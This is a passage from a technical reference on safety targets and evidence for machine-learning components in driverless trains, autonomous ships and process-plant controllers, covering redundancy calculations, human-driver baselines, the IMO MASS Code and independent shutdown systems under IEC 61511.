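Gleirscher and colleagues conclude from published results that both kinds of channel currently miss at least 2% of obstacles. They use 4% in their main example and assume that the train meets an obstacle, or receives badly degraded images, twice a day.

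| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| One channel misses an obstacle | assumed | 0.04 |
| Both channels in a module miss it | 0.04² | 0.0016 |
| One module alone, per hour | 0.0016 × 2/24 | 1.3×10⁻⁴ |
| All three modules miss it | 0.0016³ | 4.1×10⁻⁹ |
| Three modules, per hour | 4.1×10⁻⁹ × 2/24 | 3.4×10⁻¹⁰ |

The paper reports 6×10⁻⁵ for a single module, but its own formula gives 1.3×10⁻⁴. The larger number also fits a later passage, which puts each module below 2×10⁻⁴ per hour. The mistake doesn't affect the final result of 3.4×10⁻¹⁰, which is nearly 300 times lower than the target.

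Gleirscher and colleagues also suggest a way to search for kinds of obstacle that the network doesn't recognise. They divide the images it classifies as obstacles into groups, then draw random obstacle images from a large database until every group has appeared. This is the coupon collector's problem, in which the rarest item takes longest to find. If many images fit no group, developers retrain the network. The search can find common kinds of unrecognised obstacle fairly quickly, but it needs around three million images for a 95% chance of finding a kind that makes up one in a million encounters.

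The calculation covers missed obstacles but not false alarms, which add up because any channel can stop the train. If each of the six channels raised one false alarm a week, the train would make an unnecessary stop almost every day.

### When the channels miss the same obstacle

Multiplying 0.04 by itself six times is correct only if a miss in one channel doesn't make a miss in the others more likely. Gleirscher and colleagues propose a test for this. For each image, a program identifies the pixels that led each channel to its result, and a statistical test checks whether the two sets of pixels are related. If they are, developers retrain the network or change its structure. Otherwise, Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that the channels miss obstacles independently.

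This conclusion doesn't follow. The two channels may use unrelated pixels, one relying on a person's head and the other on the legs, and still both miss a person in dark clothing at dusk. The calculation requires the rate at which the channels fail together, but the test compares how they reach their results.

Suppose 5% of a module's misses are obstacles that all three modules miss. All three then miss 0.05 × 0.0016 = 0.00008 of obstacles. With two encounters a day, that is about 6.7×10⁻⁶ missed obstacles per hour, 67 times the target of 10⁻⁷. To meet the target, fewer than about one in 1,300 of a module's misses can be shared by all three.

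The system can fail to meet the target even if the channels share no design weakness, because some obstacles are harder to see than others. Suppose 90% of encounters are easy, and each channel misses 1% of these obstacles. The other 10% are hard, and each channel misses 31%. The average miss rate is still 4%. Suppose also that the channels miss obstacles independently within each group. In hard conditions, all six miss an obstacle with probability 0.31⁶, or about 0.0009. Over all encounters, this gives a failure rate of 7.4×10⁻⁶ per hour, 74 times the target.

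Bad weather can affect every channel at once. Gleirscher and colleagues expect at least one channel to detect a blank or noisy picture and stop the train. This may work in dense fog, but thin fog leaves shapes in the image, so the cameras appear to be working while every channel has a harder task.

Measuring shared misses directly would take as much testing as testing the whole system. At two encounters a day, the target of 10⁻⁷ per hour allows one missed obstacle in about 830,000. By the same rule of three, a test needs 2.5 million varied encounters without all six channels missing the same obstacle. Redundancy may well make the train safer, but it doesn't reduce the evidence needed to prove that the train meets the target unless engineers can justify the channels' independence in another way.

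Using different kinds of channel helps, but nobody has measured well how much. Two networks trained on the same photographs will both be affected by any gaps or wrong labels in that data. Replacing one network with conventional image processing removes the shared training data, but both channels still depend on cameras in the same weather. Radar works better in fog than cameras do, and Gleirscher and colleagues suggest adding radar and lidar. Even then, a person lying between the rails may be difficult for all three types of sensor to detect.

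EN 50129 accepts redundancy as an argument only against random hardware faults, so Gleirscher and colleagues turn to ANSI/UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products that lets engineers include errors from imperfect training. Braband and Schäbe observed that the standard's 2019 draft covers what a safety case should argue but not how to argue it.

### How detection changes with conditions

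Herd, Kelly and Trapp (August 2026), in *CUBICS*, show how much detection can vary. They trained YOLOv12, a recent object detector, on a large collection of road images and counted how many people it found in different conditions.

| Conditions | People found | People missed | Estimated share found | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 16,101 | 8,549 | 0.65 | 0.0001 |
| Clear, daytime | 2,758 | 1,484 | 0.65 | 0.0005 |
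| Rain, night | 218 | 157 | 0.58 | 0.005 |
| Fog, dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 0.25 | 0.083 |

A railway can't use the 35% miss rate directly in the freight train calculation. The rate comes from road scenes and counts missing a distant, half-hidden pedestrian as much as missing one nearby. It also counts each image separately, while a train would usually have many images of the same person. Still, 35% is far above the assumed 4%, and the table supports the objection about clustering. If six channels each missed 75% of people in fog, they would all miss the same person 18% of the time, even if their errors were independent.

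The fog figure is itself uncertain because it comes from only 22 people. The true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 45%. CUBICS is a method for keeping track of this uncertainty, and it works as follows:

1. Engineers divide the operating domain into situations, such as "fog, dawn or dusk".
2. For each situation, they count successes and failures. With a neutral starting assumption, the estimated success rate is (successes + 1) / (trials + 2), and the uncertainty is 2 / (trials + 2).
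3. If they are unsure which situation applied, they divide the observation between the possibilities. For example, a miss that happened in fog with 80% probability adds 0.8 to the misses in fog and 0.2 to those in clear weather.
4. They weight each situation by how often it occurs to obtain an overall estimate.

The overall estimate for people is 0.65, the same as in a simple pooled count, but its uncertainty is 21 times larger because it accounts for how little is known about fog.

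Separate estimates for each situation make service records more useful on a new line. Suppose fog at dawn or dusk accounts for 20% of encounters there, and clear daytime for the rest. The expected share found is then 0.8 × 0.65 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.57. This relaxes Ladkin and Littlewood's condition of identical inputs, because inputs only have to match within each situation. The railway could also see that it needs more foggy images before running the train in fog.

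Herd and colleagues acknowledge several limits of the method. Errors may still cluster within a situation, for example among people in dark clothing at night. Each new condition multiplies the number of situations, so many will have almost no data. In their test set, a truck on a foggy night appeared only once, and the detector missed it. The method gives old evidence as much weight as new, even if the detector's performance has changed, and it provides no estimate for a situation that nobody thought to include. It is therefore more useful for finding where evidence is missing than for proving a very low failure rate.

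### From a system target to a limit per image

Before training begins, a developer also needs to know how well the network must perform. Pai derives a requirement for each image from a safety target. His example is a camera system that warns pilots when a taxiing aircraft approaches a "no entry" sign. The system may fail to confirm a sign in at most 2×10⁻⁴ of taxi operations, a modest target because the pilots also look for the signs.

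The system examines 12 images as the aircraft approaches and confirms the sign if the network finds it in at least six. It therefore fails if the network misses the sign in seven or more. If each image is an independent trial with a miss probability *p*, the probability of failure is

P = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i = 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* images from 12. At *p* = 0.124, the system just meets the target. Pai sets the limit at 0.1, which gives a failure probability of about 5×10⁻⁵. A network that misses one image in ten can thus be part of a system that misses one sign in 20,000.

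Pai calculates that developers need at least 26,393 independent test images to check the limit with a suitable margin. Halving the margin would quadruple that number.

Pai acknowledges that the images from one approach to a sign are not independent. He argues that the formula is still suitable for setting requirements, though not for verifying them, and that the requirements meet the safety target by construction. The last claim is too strong. Suppose one sign in ten is so faded that the network misses it in all 12 images. The network still meets the limit of 0.1 per image, but the system fails at 10% of signs, 500 times the target.

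Testing complete approaches avoids this problem. About 15,000 separate approaches without a failure would support the target of 2×10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence, far fewer than the 2.5 million encounters needed for the freight train. Most of the difference comes from the target, which is less strict because the pilots remain responsible for noticing the sign.

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) links the accident rate of road vehicles to how often hazards occur, how long they last and how long the perception system fails to detect them. The duration of a failure matters on a railway too, because a train at 120 km/h covers about 3 metres in a tenth of a second and over 300 metres in ten seconds. An average miss rate per image does not distinguish 100 separate failures of a tenth of a second from a single failure of ten seconds.

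### Verdict: kept with new evidence

The limit on dangerous failures should stay the same when a system uses machine learning. A person on the track is in the same danger whether the train fails to brake because of a broken relay or a badly trained network. Braband and Schäbe make a similar point about safety integrity levels (SILs), which engineers derive from the consequences of failure while treating the control system as a black box.

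Hardware failure rates and a rigorous software process are no longer enough to show that a system meets its target, because they leave out model errors that tests have already found. Giving the model part of the failure budget is a sound way to account for these errors, provided the estimated failure rate applies to a stated operating domain. The developer should test complete encounters, report the results separately for each condition, and state how often encounters occur. If the design has several learned channels, the assessor should allow for cases that more than one channel misses, and accept a lower failure rate only with direct evidence.

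A SIL 1 function that acts on demand could meet these conditions with a few dozen well-chosen tests, and a condition monitor could meet them with its maintenance records. An obstacle detector with a target of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour probably couldn't meet them before entering service. The railway would then need a conventional system that catches the detector's errors, or a good reason to accept a less strict target.

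## Being at least as safe as the ship or train it replaces

An obstacle detector that can't meet a target of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour may still prevent more collisions than a train driver does. Some rail and ship rules allow for this by requiring a new system to be no less safe than the one it replaces, rather than to meet a fixed failure rate.

An absolute target and a comparison with human drivers can require very different performance. Suppose a train comes upon a person on the track once in 10,000 hours of running. To keep collisions to 10⁻⁷ per hour, it would have to avoid hitting 999 of every 1,000 people. If drivers on the same line avoid hitting 300 of every 1,000, a driverless train would only have to avoid 300 to be as safe as they are. Matching the drivers may therefore be too easy if they do badly. But the absolute target may be impossible to meet, because some people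 step out when the train is too close to stop.

### Non-regression in French and European rail law

In French rail law, this principle is *globalement au moins équivalent* ("globally at least equivalent"), or GAME. EPSF, the French rail safety authority, explains it in *Conditions for authorising the use of systems incorporating machine learning algorithms* (2023). Anyone who adds or modifies a subsystem must show that the railway as a whole doesn't become less safe. EPSF admits that it has no expertise in machine learning and describes the note as its initial thinking.

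In an explicit safety demonstration, EPSF expects the company to assess each hazardous situation separately, against a threshold that depends on how severe the accident could be. This is stricter than the word "globally" suggests, since that word implies a gain in safety in one place could make up for a loss in another. If a driverless train hit fewer people but stopped more often beside trackside fires, the company would have to assess both hazards and meet the threshold for each.

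EU Regulation 402/2013 sets out three ways to show that a risk is acceptable:

- Codes of practice: the company follows recognised rules and standards that already control the risk.
- Reference system: the company compares the new system with a similar one that has proved acceptably safe in use.
- Explicit risk estimation: the company works out how often accidents would happen and how severe they would be.

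The first way is of little use for a learned obstacle detector, because the rail software standard marks machine learning as not recommended at SIL 1 and above and sets no alternative rules for it. EPSF sees explicit estimation as the natural choice for technology with no established practice or similar predecessor.

For explicit estimation, point 2.5.5 of the regulation's annex gives design targets for technical systems. If a failure could lead directly to a catastrophic accident, which typically kills several people, the company need not reduce the risk further once the failure rate is down to 10⁻⁹ per hour. For a critical accident, which affects few people but kills at least one, the target is 10⁻⁷ per hour. Point 2.5.11 allows a less strict target if the company can demonstrate that the country's existing level of safety will be maintained. EPSF concludes that non-regression is the minimum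 required.

A train operator can therefore present the human driver as a reference system, or use point 2.5.11 to argue for a weaker target than 10⁻⁷. Both options involve a comparison with human drivers, so the operator needs to know how safe drivers are.

### Whether a driver can be a reference system

Tagiew and Balaji (2025), in *Measuring Train Driver Performance as Key to Approval of Driverless Trains*, argue that a train driver can be a reference system. They work at the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research, part of the federal rail authority, but the paper isn't an official position. The regulation requires a reference system to have an acceptable safety record and to be one the country would still approve today. Its functions, interfaces, and operating and environmental conditions must be similar to those of the new system.

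The requirement is only for similar functions, so a detector doesn't have to reproduce everything a driver does. Tagiew and Balaji divide the driver's work into functions and compare the machine with the human on each. For the interfaces, they report a consensus that a colour camera is similar enough to a human eye, so a detector that uses such cameras would need only a fairly simple performance comparison.

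The weakest part of this argument is the comparison between a camera and an eye. Both receive visible light, but a trained network processes the image very differently from a person, and its errors arise in that processing. The argument could also favor a less safe design. Lidar and radar have no human counterpart, so a train that relies on them doesn't have a similar interface. Its maker would have to find another reference system or use one of the other two principles. The maker of a camera-only train could use the simpler comparison, even though the train with lidar would probably be safer in the dark.

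Point 2.5.11 avoids this problem because it concerns the level of safety and doesn't require similar interfaces. An operator can probably use a driver's performance to justify the target for a learned detector, whatever its sensors. The regulation doesn't specify how to measure that performance.

Digitale Schiene Deutschland's *AutomatedTrain sensor set* requires the sensors and detection software to be at least as powerful as a train driver. It also requires that heavy rain, fog, snow and darkness not significantly impair the sensors. This second requirement is stricter, because darkness greatly impairs drivers.

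### How well drivers detect obstacles

Tagiew and Balaji collected published measurements of how far away people detect objects on the track. The table gives a selection, with the range in brackets where they report one.

| Object and conditions | Typical distance at detection | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Person in a safety jacket, by day | 400 m | German field experiments |
| Person, by day | 240 m | German field experiments |
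| Person or car, at night | Under 60 m | German field experiments |
| Adult-sized target, good visibility | 323 m (147–600 m) | Russian field experiments |
| Child-sized target, good visibility | 186 m (106–320 m) | Russian field experiments |
| Tree, train at 50–70 km/h | 60 m (50–130 m) | Japanese accident statistics |
| Fallen rock, train at 20–120 km/h | 30 m (7–100 m) | Japanese accident statistics |

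The accident statistics give much shorter distances than the experiments. One likely reason is that the statistics leave out most cases in which the driver saw the obstacle early and stopped. A railway that took its baseline from accidents would therefore set an easier target for the detector than one that used experiments. Tagiew and Balaji add that results from other countries may not satisfy the regulation, which requires similar operating and environmental conditions.

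Train drivers often see a person too late to avoid a collision. A train that brakes at 1 metre per second squared as soon as its driver sees someone 240 metres ahead can stop in time only if it is travelling at about 79 km/h or less. If the person is 60 metres ahead, the limit is about 39 km/h. A driver on a fast line at night therefore has almost no chance of stopping for a person, although sounding the horn may still help.

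Accident records confirm that drivers can't prevent most collisions. In *Analysing Railway Accidents*, Lahneche, Haag and colleagues (2024) analysed two years of data from an unnamed European region. Drivers avoided about 28% of collisions in good visibility (95% confidence interval 16 to 40%) and about 12% in all conditions together. They propose that autonomous trains should at least match the drivers' record.

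To allow for the width of that interval, a careful assessor would require the detector to avoid more than 40% of collisions, in case drivers are that good. If the detector's true rate is 60%, about 40 realistic encounters would usually be enough to show with 95% confidence that it exceeds 40%. By comparison, the freight train with six detection channels needed 2.5 million encounters to support its absolute target. But the 40 encounters would have to include people stepping out at the last moment as often as they do on real lines, and nobody knows precisely how often that is.

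The percentage of collisions avoided depends on the train's brakes as well as the driver's eyesight. On a line where trains stop quickly, the same driver avoids more collisions. A fair comparison would test the detector and the driver on the same train and line, with the same obstacles, so that only the detection differs.

The ATO-SENSE project, funded by the German Centre for Rail Traffic Research, came close to such a comparison by measuring drivers in simulators. *ATO-Sense*, a summary by the German Aerospace Center (DLR), describes driver performance as a possible benchmark for automated trains. Tagiew and Balaji report 711 measurements from 43 qualified drivers, 18 at the Technical University of Berlin and 25 at DLR. The drivers drove simulated trains at 40, 100 or 160 km/h and sounded the horn when they saw an orange or brown cube on or near the track. The cubes were 90 or 180 cm wide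 and appeared about 800 metres ahead.

In the project's final report, *Funktionale Anforderungen an Sensorik und Logik einer ATO-Einheit*, Milius, Cogan and colleagues (2025) found that size, contrast and speed all affected reaction times. Size had at least twice as much effect as contrast. They built a model that predicts reaction times in given conditions, but the project did not focus on whether those predictions should become binding targets for machines.

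As a baseline, the data have several weaknesses:

- Neither the report nor the cleaned data give the number of cubes that drivers missed, as Tagiew and Balaji point out. A reaction time exists only for a driver who reacted, so the most dangerous cases are absent.
- The drivers knew that cubes would appear, and on some routes they met eight in about half an hour. A driver in service may go months without an obstacle and pay less attention.
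- The two simulators displayed the same cube at different sizes. When a 90 cm cube first appeared at DLR, it looked as large as a real one would at about 460 metres, not 800. The Berlin simulator was close to the correct size.
- All the cubes were on straight track, and none looked or moved like a person.

Researchers may be able to count the missed cubes from the raw data. Until someone does, the only error probabilities available from these German projects are those of ATO-RISK, a companion project on acceptable risk. Its engineers estimated them with human reliability analysis, in which specialists work out how likely an error is from the task and its conditions, without observing drivers. Tagiew and Balaji describe this as the least realistic method.

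### The IMO's code for autonomous ships

Equivalence is the main test in the MASS Code, a voluntary code that the IMO adopted in May 2026. According to a position paper by the International Association of Classification Societies (IACS, 2026), an earlier plan was to adopt the code one session sooner.

According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026), a working group is to start work in December 2026 on a framework for an experience-building phase, in which governments apply the code and collect data. The IMO plans to develop a mandatory version in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. DNV reports that the IMO could adopt the mandatory version before the experience-building phase is complete, and that the committee may have to revisit the dates.

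According to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships* (2026), the code covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more. The full text, IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*, also invites governments to apply it to smaller ships where practicable. The code excludes warships and high-speed cargo craft, and it applies only when the flag state considers other rules impracticable or insufficient.

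A single autonomous function can bring a ship under the code, even with a full crew on board. Collision avoidance software that changes the ship's course by itself would clearly count. Software that only proposes a course might count too, because the code's definition of a control action includes analysing information as well as carrying out a manoeuvre.

The MASS Code has three parts. Part I covers scope and definitions. Part II contains principles for every autonomous ship, including approval, risk assessment, system design and software. Part III covers particular functions such as navigation and fire protection. Goerlandt explains in *Risk assessment validity in the MASS Code* that the code is goal-based. It sets high-level goals and translates them into functional requirements and expected performances, without prescribing a technology.

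The code's functional requirement for collision avoidance is a means of acting in accordance with the international collision regulations. The expected performances are that course and speed changes are timely, are based on a risk assessment, and don't create another intolerable risk. The code defines an intolerable risk as one that is neither negligible nor tolerable, which doesn't help an assessor decide whether passing 300 metres from a fishing boat is acceptable.

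The equivalence test appears in the preamble, the objectives and the chapters on approval and risk assessment, each time as the level of safety "expected of a conventional ship". "Expected" could mean the safety that conventional ships achieve, including those with tired officers who break the rules, or the safety of a ship whose crew follows every rule. A learned system could well meet the first standard and fail the second. The code gives no collision rate for either, and leaves the applicant to agree the evaluation criteria with the flag state.

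### Approval, risk assessment and software

The approval process has five steps: preliminary design, preliminary approval, testing, final approval and operation. The applicant describes how the ship will operate, divides tasks between people and machines, and lists every departure from existing rules. For each departure, the applicant should use the risk analysis to justify treating the alternative as equivalent. Before final approval, the applicant summarises these justifications and links the test reports to the test plan.

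The test plan should include incorrect and unexpected inputs, faults and failures. The IMO recommends simulations or model tests before full-scale testing, but doesn't accept simulation as a replacement for it. A flag state can issue a provisional certificate that lets the ship operate in a stated area for a stated period during tests.

The risk assessment has to cover random, systematic and systemic failures. Systemic failures arise from the way parts of a system interact. The assessment should also consider events that affect several systems at once, such as fog that degrades every camera. Layers of mitigation that are mostly independent of each other should limit the consequences, with more layers where the risk is higher.

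The code lists several suitable methods, including IEC 61508 and the Risk Based Assessment Tool (RBAT). DNV developed RBAT for the European Maritime Safety Agency (EMSA) to assess whether new uses of automation are as safe as conventional shipping. These methods help an applicant find hazards and judge mitigations, but they can't supply a missing error rate for a trained network or a ship's officer.

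None of the software chapter's eight principles mentions machine learning. Two are fairly easy to apply to a trained network: software must have a stated operating domain, and its developers must test and assure it throughout its life. The others cover topics such as security, accountability and human control.

The principle on explainability may be the hardest to meet. Under it, software should be explainable at all stages of its life and for all its decisions. On a strict reading, this would exclude a deep network that identifies ships in camera images, since nobody can fully explain why it classified a particular group of pixels as a fishing boat. The next sentence of the code is milder. It concerns whether staff understand the technology and whether the methods and data sources are open to audit, which a developer could probably satisfy with good documentation. The principle on bias is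 a single-sentence requirement that developers prevent it, and includes no test of whether they have.

### How classification societies apply the rules

Applicants need more detailed rules than these, and classification societies provide many of them. In its software chapter, the IMO refers to UR E22, a requirement for computer-based systems that IACS members share. UR E22 sorts systems by what happens if they fail:

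| Category | Effect of a failure | Typical systems |
|---|---|---|
| I | No danger to people, the ship or the environment | Software that only provides information |
| II | Could eventually become dangerous | Alarm and monitoring systems, remote control of ballast valves |
| III | Could become dangerous immediately | Control of propulsion and steering |

The higher categories require more documents and tests, and a class surveyor attends the factory tests for categories II and III. Software that steers a ship around other vessels would belong in category III, while a program that reports engine wear to staff might fall into category I. However, UR E22 excludes navigation equipment that SOLAS already requires, so it may cover only part of a collision avoidance system. Unlike SILs, the categories have no failure rates attached, so they determine how thoroughly a supplier must document and test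 the software but don't limit how often it may miss a vessel.

DNV's guidance is more specific. Its guideline on autonomous and remotely operated ships, DNV-CG-0264, also uses the safety of conventional ships as its standard, and sets out the applicant's steps from describing the operation through risk analysis to testing. Its recommended practice on AI-enabled systems, DNV-RP-0671, recommends an argument in which evidence supports each claim about the system. Such an argument suits a learned component better than a code review does. But supporting a claim such as "detects vessels as well as a competent officer" still requires measuring how well competent officers detect vessels.

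Japan's MEGURI 2040 programme shows the kind of evidence an applicant might bring. ClassNK (2023), the Japanese classification society, reports that five consortia tested autonomous navigation on commercial routes with a tourist boat, coastal container ships and large ferries. Supervised by seafarers on board, the ships sailed from berth to berth and automatically avoided other vessels, including working fishing boats. These were demonstrations, not approvals of the navigation function, and would belong to the testing step under the MASS Code.

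Successful voyages are good evidence that the software can handle real traffic, but much weaker evidence that an autonomous ship is at least as safe as a conventional one. Suppose conventional ships of a certain type have one serious collision in 100 ship-years. Showing with 95% confidence that an autonomous ship does no worse would take about 300 ship-years without a serious collision, or 30 years for a fleet of ten. The supervising crew makes the record harder to interpret, because an officer may have prevented a collision by taking over.

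A flag state could get useful evidence sooner by putting officers and the software through the same several hundred crossing situations in a simulator, then comparing how early each changed course, how closely they passed other ships and how often they broke the collision regulations. Sea trials, with every crew intervention recorded, could check whether the simulator was realistic.

### Different failures and different victims

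Even a perfectly measured average can hide a loss of safety in some conditions. Suppose 100 people are on the track over some period, 60 by day and 40 at night. Drivers avoid hitting 20 by day and 2 at night. A learned detector with lidar avoids 14 by day and 18 at night. The detector saves ten more people in total, but the train hits six more people by day. A railway might accept this, but it should do so knowingly. It should also find out whether the six have something in common, such as using a wheelchair.

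Learned components can also make errors that a person would rarely make. In an example from EPSF, a detector sorts what is ahead of the train into categories such as human, tree, rock or smoke. The train brakes for a human, a tree or a rock, so confusing these three does no harm. For smoke, it accelerates to the maximum permitted speed, because stopping beside a fire could set the train alight. If the detector mistakes a person for smoke, the train accelerates towards them. This error would count as a success in a comparison that measured only how often the detector and the driver notice an object.

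Trains that run the same frozen model share its errors. Human drivers differ, and one who nearly hits someone at a crossing where the low sun is blinding can warn the others. A fleet with identical detectors could make the same mistake at that crossing every sunny morning until someone notices the pattern.

Drivers also have duties beyond obstacle detection, which a comparison limited to that function would overlook. They usually notice when the train has hit something and can stop and call for help. A driverless train might hit a person in a sensor's blind spot and continue. *Aufprall- und Überfahrerkennung im automatisierten Schienenverkehr* (2025) therefore describes impact detection as an important addition to obstacle detection.

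Autonomous ships could change who is at risk. A cargo ship with no crew can't lose any seafarers, so it could collide with fishing boats more often than a conventional ship and still cause fewer deaths overall. The MASS Code's opening paragraph on risk assessment mentions people on board, the environment and the ship itself, but not people on other vessels. Other parts of the code, including the rules on collision avoidance, protect other ships, so a careful flag state would count those people. It would be safer to make this explicit in the mandatory version.

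Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, notes that the draft code defines autonomous functions as working without human intervention but also requires human oversight. She doubts whether any function could be completely autonomous in practice. In the equivalence test, the flag state is therefore comparing a conventional crew with a combination of software and people. The result depends partly on how well those people supervise, so it wouldn't carry over to a ship with fewer of them.

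These objections are serious, but they don't justify dropping the comparison. At night, drivers see a person from less than 60 metres away, and a railway that ignored this could reject a detector that would save lives. An absolute target doesn't show whether the people already doing the job come close to meeting it.

### Verdict: kept with new evidence

"No less safe than the existing system" is still a reasonable requirement for a learned component. The usual proof relies on the two systems being similar enough that the old one's good service record is evidence that the new one is safe. A trained network is too different from a driver or a ship's officer for this to work, and the records of drivers and officers contain too little data to rely on.

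The evidence should start with a measured human baseline that includes missed obstacles as well as reaction times. The applicant should compare the machine with people in the same encounters and report the results separately for conditions such as night, fog and low sun. Where the machine does worse, the applicant should explain why the reduction in safety is acceptable and who bears it. The comparison should also cover any other safety duties the human performed, and use the pessimistic end of the baseline when the data are uncertain.

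An obstacle detector might pass such a comparison well before anyone could demonstrate that it achieves 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, particularly at night. The German simulator data aren't yet good enough to set the target. Ship collision avoidance is further behind because the MASS Code has no numerical baseline, but flag states could use the experience-building phase to collect data for one.

Comparisons are easier in process plants, which usually have years of pressure records from the conventional controller that a learned one replaces. Shutdowns may be too rare to compare, but smaller excursions past an alarm limit happen more often, and a year of operation could show whether they have increased. For condition monitoring, staff can keep inspecting a valve as before and count the faults that they and the monitor each find.

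## Independent protection around a learned controller

Comparing a learned component with a driver or an operator still requires measuring how well it performs. Process engineers have long reduced their reliance on that measurement by accepting that the control system will sometimes fail and installing a separate system that shuts the process down when it does. The requirement pattern is "protection shall be independent of control". This independence is probably the main reason learned controllers already move valves in chemical plants while learned obstacle detectors on European main lines remain in trials.

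### What the rules separate

*Control systems*, by the British safety regulator HSE, distinguishes control, which keeps a process within its normal operating limits, from protection, which keeps it within its safe operating limits. A reactor vessel that bursts at 50 bar might normally run between 28 and 32 bar, with a shutdown system that acts only when the pressure reaches 40 bar.

Under clause 11.2.4 of the 2016 edition of IEC 61511, if a plant doesn't intend to qualify its basic process control system to the standard, engineers must make the safety instrumented system separate and independent enough to preserve its safety integrity. The 2003 edition applied this requirement to the design of the control system instead. The newer wording suits a learned controller better, because engineers can fully review a shutdown system but not a trained network.

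A plant could in principle avoid separating its control and safety systems by qualifying the whole control system as a safety system. This is hardly practical for a learned controller, which would then have to satisfy the technique tables in IEC 61508.

The two systems may exchange operating information and share a sensor or valve. Clause 11.2.10 forbids sharing a device if a single failure of it could both cause a demand on the shutdown function and stop that function from responding, unless an analysis confirms that the overall risk is acceptable.

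Norway's offshore rules require fire and gas detection, emergency shutdown and process safety systems to be able to work independently of other systems, with no exception for a qualified control system. These requirements appear in Havtil's *§ 32 Fire and gas detection system*, *§ 33 Emergency shutdown system* and *§ 34 Process safety system*. § 34 also requires two independent levels of safety to protect equipment. Havtil applies the same fire and gas detection rule to onshore plants.

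According to the guidance to § 32, independence means that the detection system comes in addition to the systems for management and control. It may interface with them as long as their failures can't adversely affect it. An operator therefore couldn't replace the fixed gas detectors with a learned process controller, even one that had become good at inferring leaks from pressure and flow. Havtil's 2025 letter to the industry on AI left these rules unchanged.

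### How much a plant may rely on ordinary control

IEC 61511 also limits what engineers may assume about the control system when they calculate how much protection a plant needs. IEC lists expanded requirements on this subject among the main changes in the 2016 edition.

| Subject | 2003 edition | 2016 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Rate of dangerous control failures that engineers may assume | No better than 10⁻⁵ per hour | No lower than 10⁻⁵ per hour |
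| Risk reduction claimed for a protective function inside the control system | Below 10 | 10 or less |
| Number of such functions claimed for one sequence of events | No stated limit | One if a control failure starts the sequence, otherwise two |

The committee changed "below 10" to "10 or less" because engineers were already claiming exactly 10, as Derbyshire (2016) explains in *The long awaited IEC 61511 edition 2*. A plant that wants to claim more than 10 has to design the control system to IEC 61511 and now also has to manage it to the standard, as Primatech's *Changes in the Second Edition of IEC 61511* (2017) points out.

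A rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour is about one failure in 11 years, which most companies round to one in 10 years. Ed Marszal, a member of the American committee for the standard, calls the figure very pessimistic in a podcast from his consultancy, Kenexis. If it were accurate, a small plant with 100 control loops would have ten dangerous failures a year. But he defends it, partly because operators can switch a loop to manual without formal approval. The rate is also the upper limit of the SIL 1 range, so a company that assumes a lower rate is claiming a SIL for its controller and has to do the work that SIL requires.

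Marszal illustrates a protective function inside the control system with a fired heater, a furnace that heats liquid flowing through tubes. If the flow drops, the tubes overheat and can burst. The safety instrumented system cuts off the fuel, but restarting the furnace is slow and expensive. Many plants therefore program the control system to turn the flame down to a minimum first. Kenexis gives this function a risk reduction factor of at most 10, and only if the plant documents and tests it.

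If a learned controller regulates the flow through those tubes, its failure could start the accident. The plant may therefore claim only one protective function in the control system, and that function must be independent of the learned controller. The guidance in part 2 of IEC 61511 describes a similar case, in which the protective function has its own logic and its own valve. A hot backup, a second controller that takes over if the first fails, doesn't count as independent because the two share parts and firmware, and two copies of the same frozen model would share even more.

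### The argument that a learned controller needs no SIL

An engineer can use these rules to argue that a learned controller needs no SIL because it performs no safety function. If the controller does something dangerous, the safety instrumented system stops the process. The risk calculation assumes that the controller will fail about once in ten years, whatever technology it uses, so nobody has to explain how the network reaches its decisions.

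The conclusion follows if four premises hold:

- The protection system can sense the hazard without using the model.
- It can take an action that makes the process safe.
- The controller needs rescuing no more often than the engineers assumed.
- No single fault or event defeats both systems.

A reactor usually satisfies the first two premises, because a transmitter measures the pressure and closing the feed valve stops it from rising. Some other functions, such as steering a ship through a narrow channel, cannot be stopped safely. The other two premises are harder to establish, and a learned controller can undermine either one even if nobody changes the shutdown system.

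### When the controller needs rescuing more often

A plant might have a shutdown function with a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of 0.01 that staff test once a year. If the function has to act once every ten years, the expected accident rate is 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 a year, or one accident every 1,000 years.

The PFD comes from hidden failures. Suppose the function fails dangerously at a constant rate λ and nobody notices until the next test, *T* years after the last one. On average, a failure stays hidden for half the interval, so

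PFD ≈ λT / 2, and λ ≈ 2 × 0.01 / 1 = 0.02 a year

Now suppose the plant installs a learned controller that pushes the pressure to the trip limit every month. Multiplying 12 demands a year by 0.01 gives 0.12 accidents a year, which is an overestimate. The shutdown function fails only once in 50 years on average. When it does, the next demand arrives within about a month and causes an accident, so accidents can't happen more often than the function fails, which is 0.02 times a year.

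If demands arrive at random *D* times a year, and at most one accident happens between tests, the rate is approximately

accidents per year ≈ λ · [1 − (1 − e^(−DT)) / (DT)]

| Demands on the shutdown function | Simple multiplication (D × PFD) | Accidents per year from the formula | One accident in about |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in ten years | 0.001 | 0.001 | 1,000 years |
| One a year | 0.01 | 0.007 | 140 years |
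| Two a year | 0.02 | 0.011 | 90 years |
| One a month | 0.12 | 0.018 | 55 years |
| One a week | 0.52 | 0.020 | 50 years |

With monthly demands, the accident rate is nearly 20 times the original estimate. The rate cannot exceed 0.02, so once a controller causes frequent demands, further deterioration adds little danger. But going from one demand in ten years to one a year already makes accidents about seven times as frequent, and a plant might not regard one trip a year as a safety problem.

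Above one demand a year, the function is also in high-demand mode, so the hourly SIL bands apply. The reactor shutdown function from the start of this reference had a PFD of 0.005, which is SIL 2. With yearly tests, that corresponds to about 1.1×10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour, which is SIL 1. The transmitter, logic and valve are the same, but the learned controller has lowered the function's SIL by raising the demand rate above one a year.

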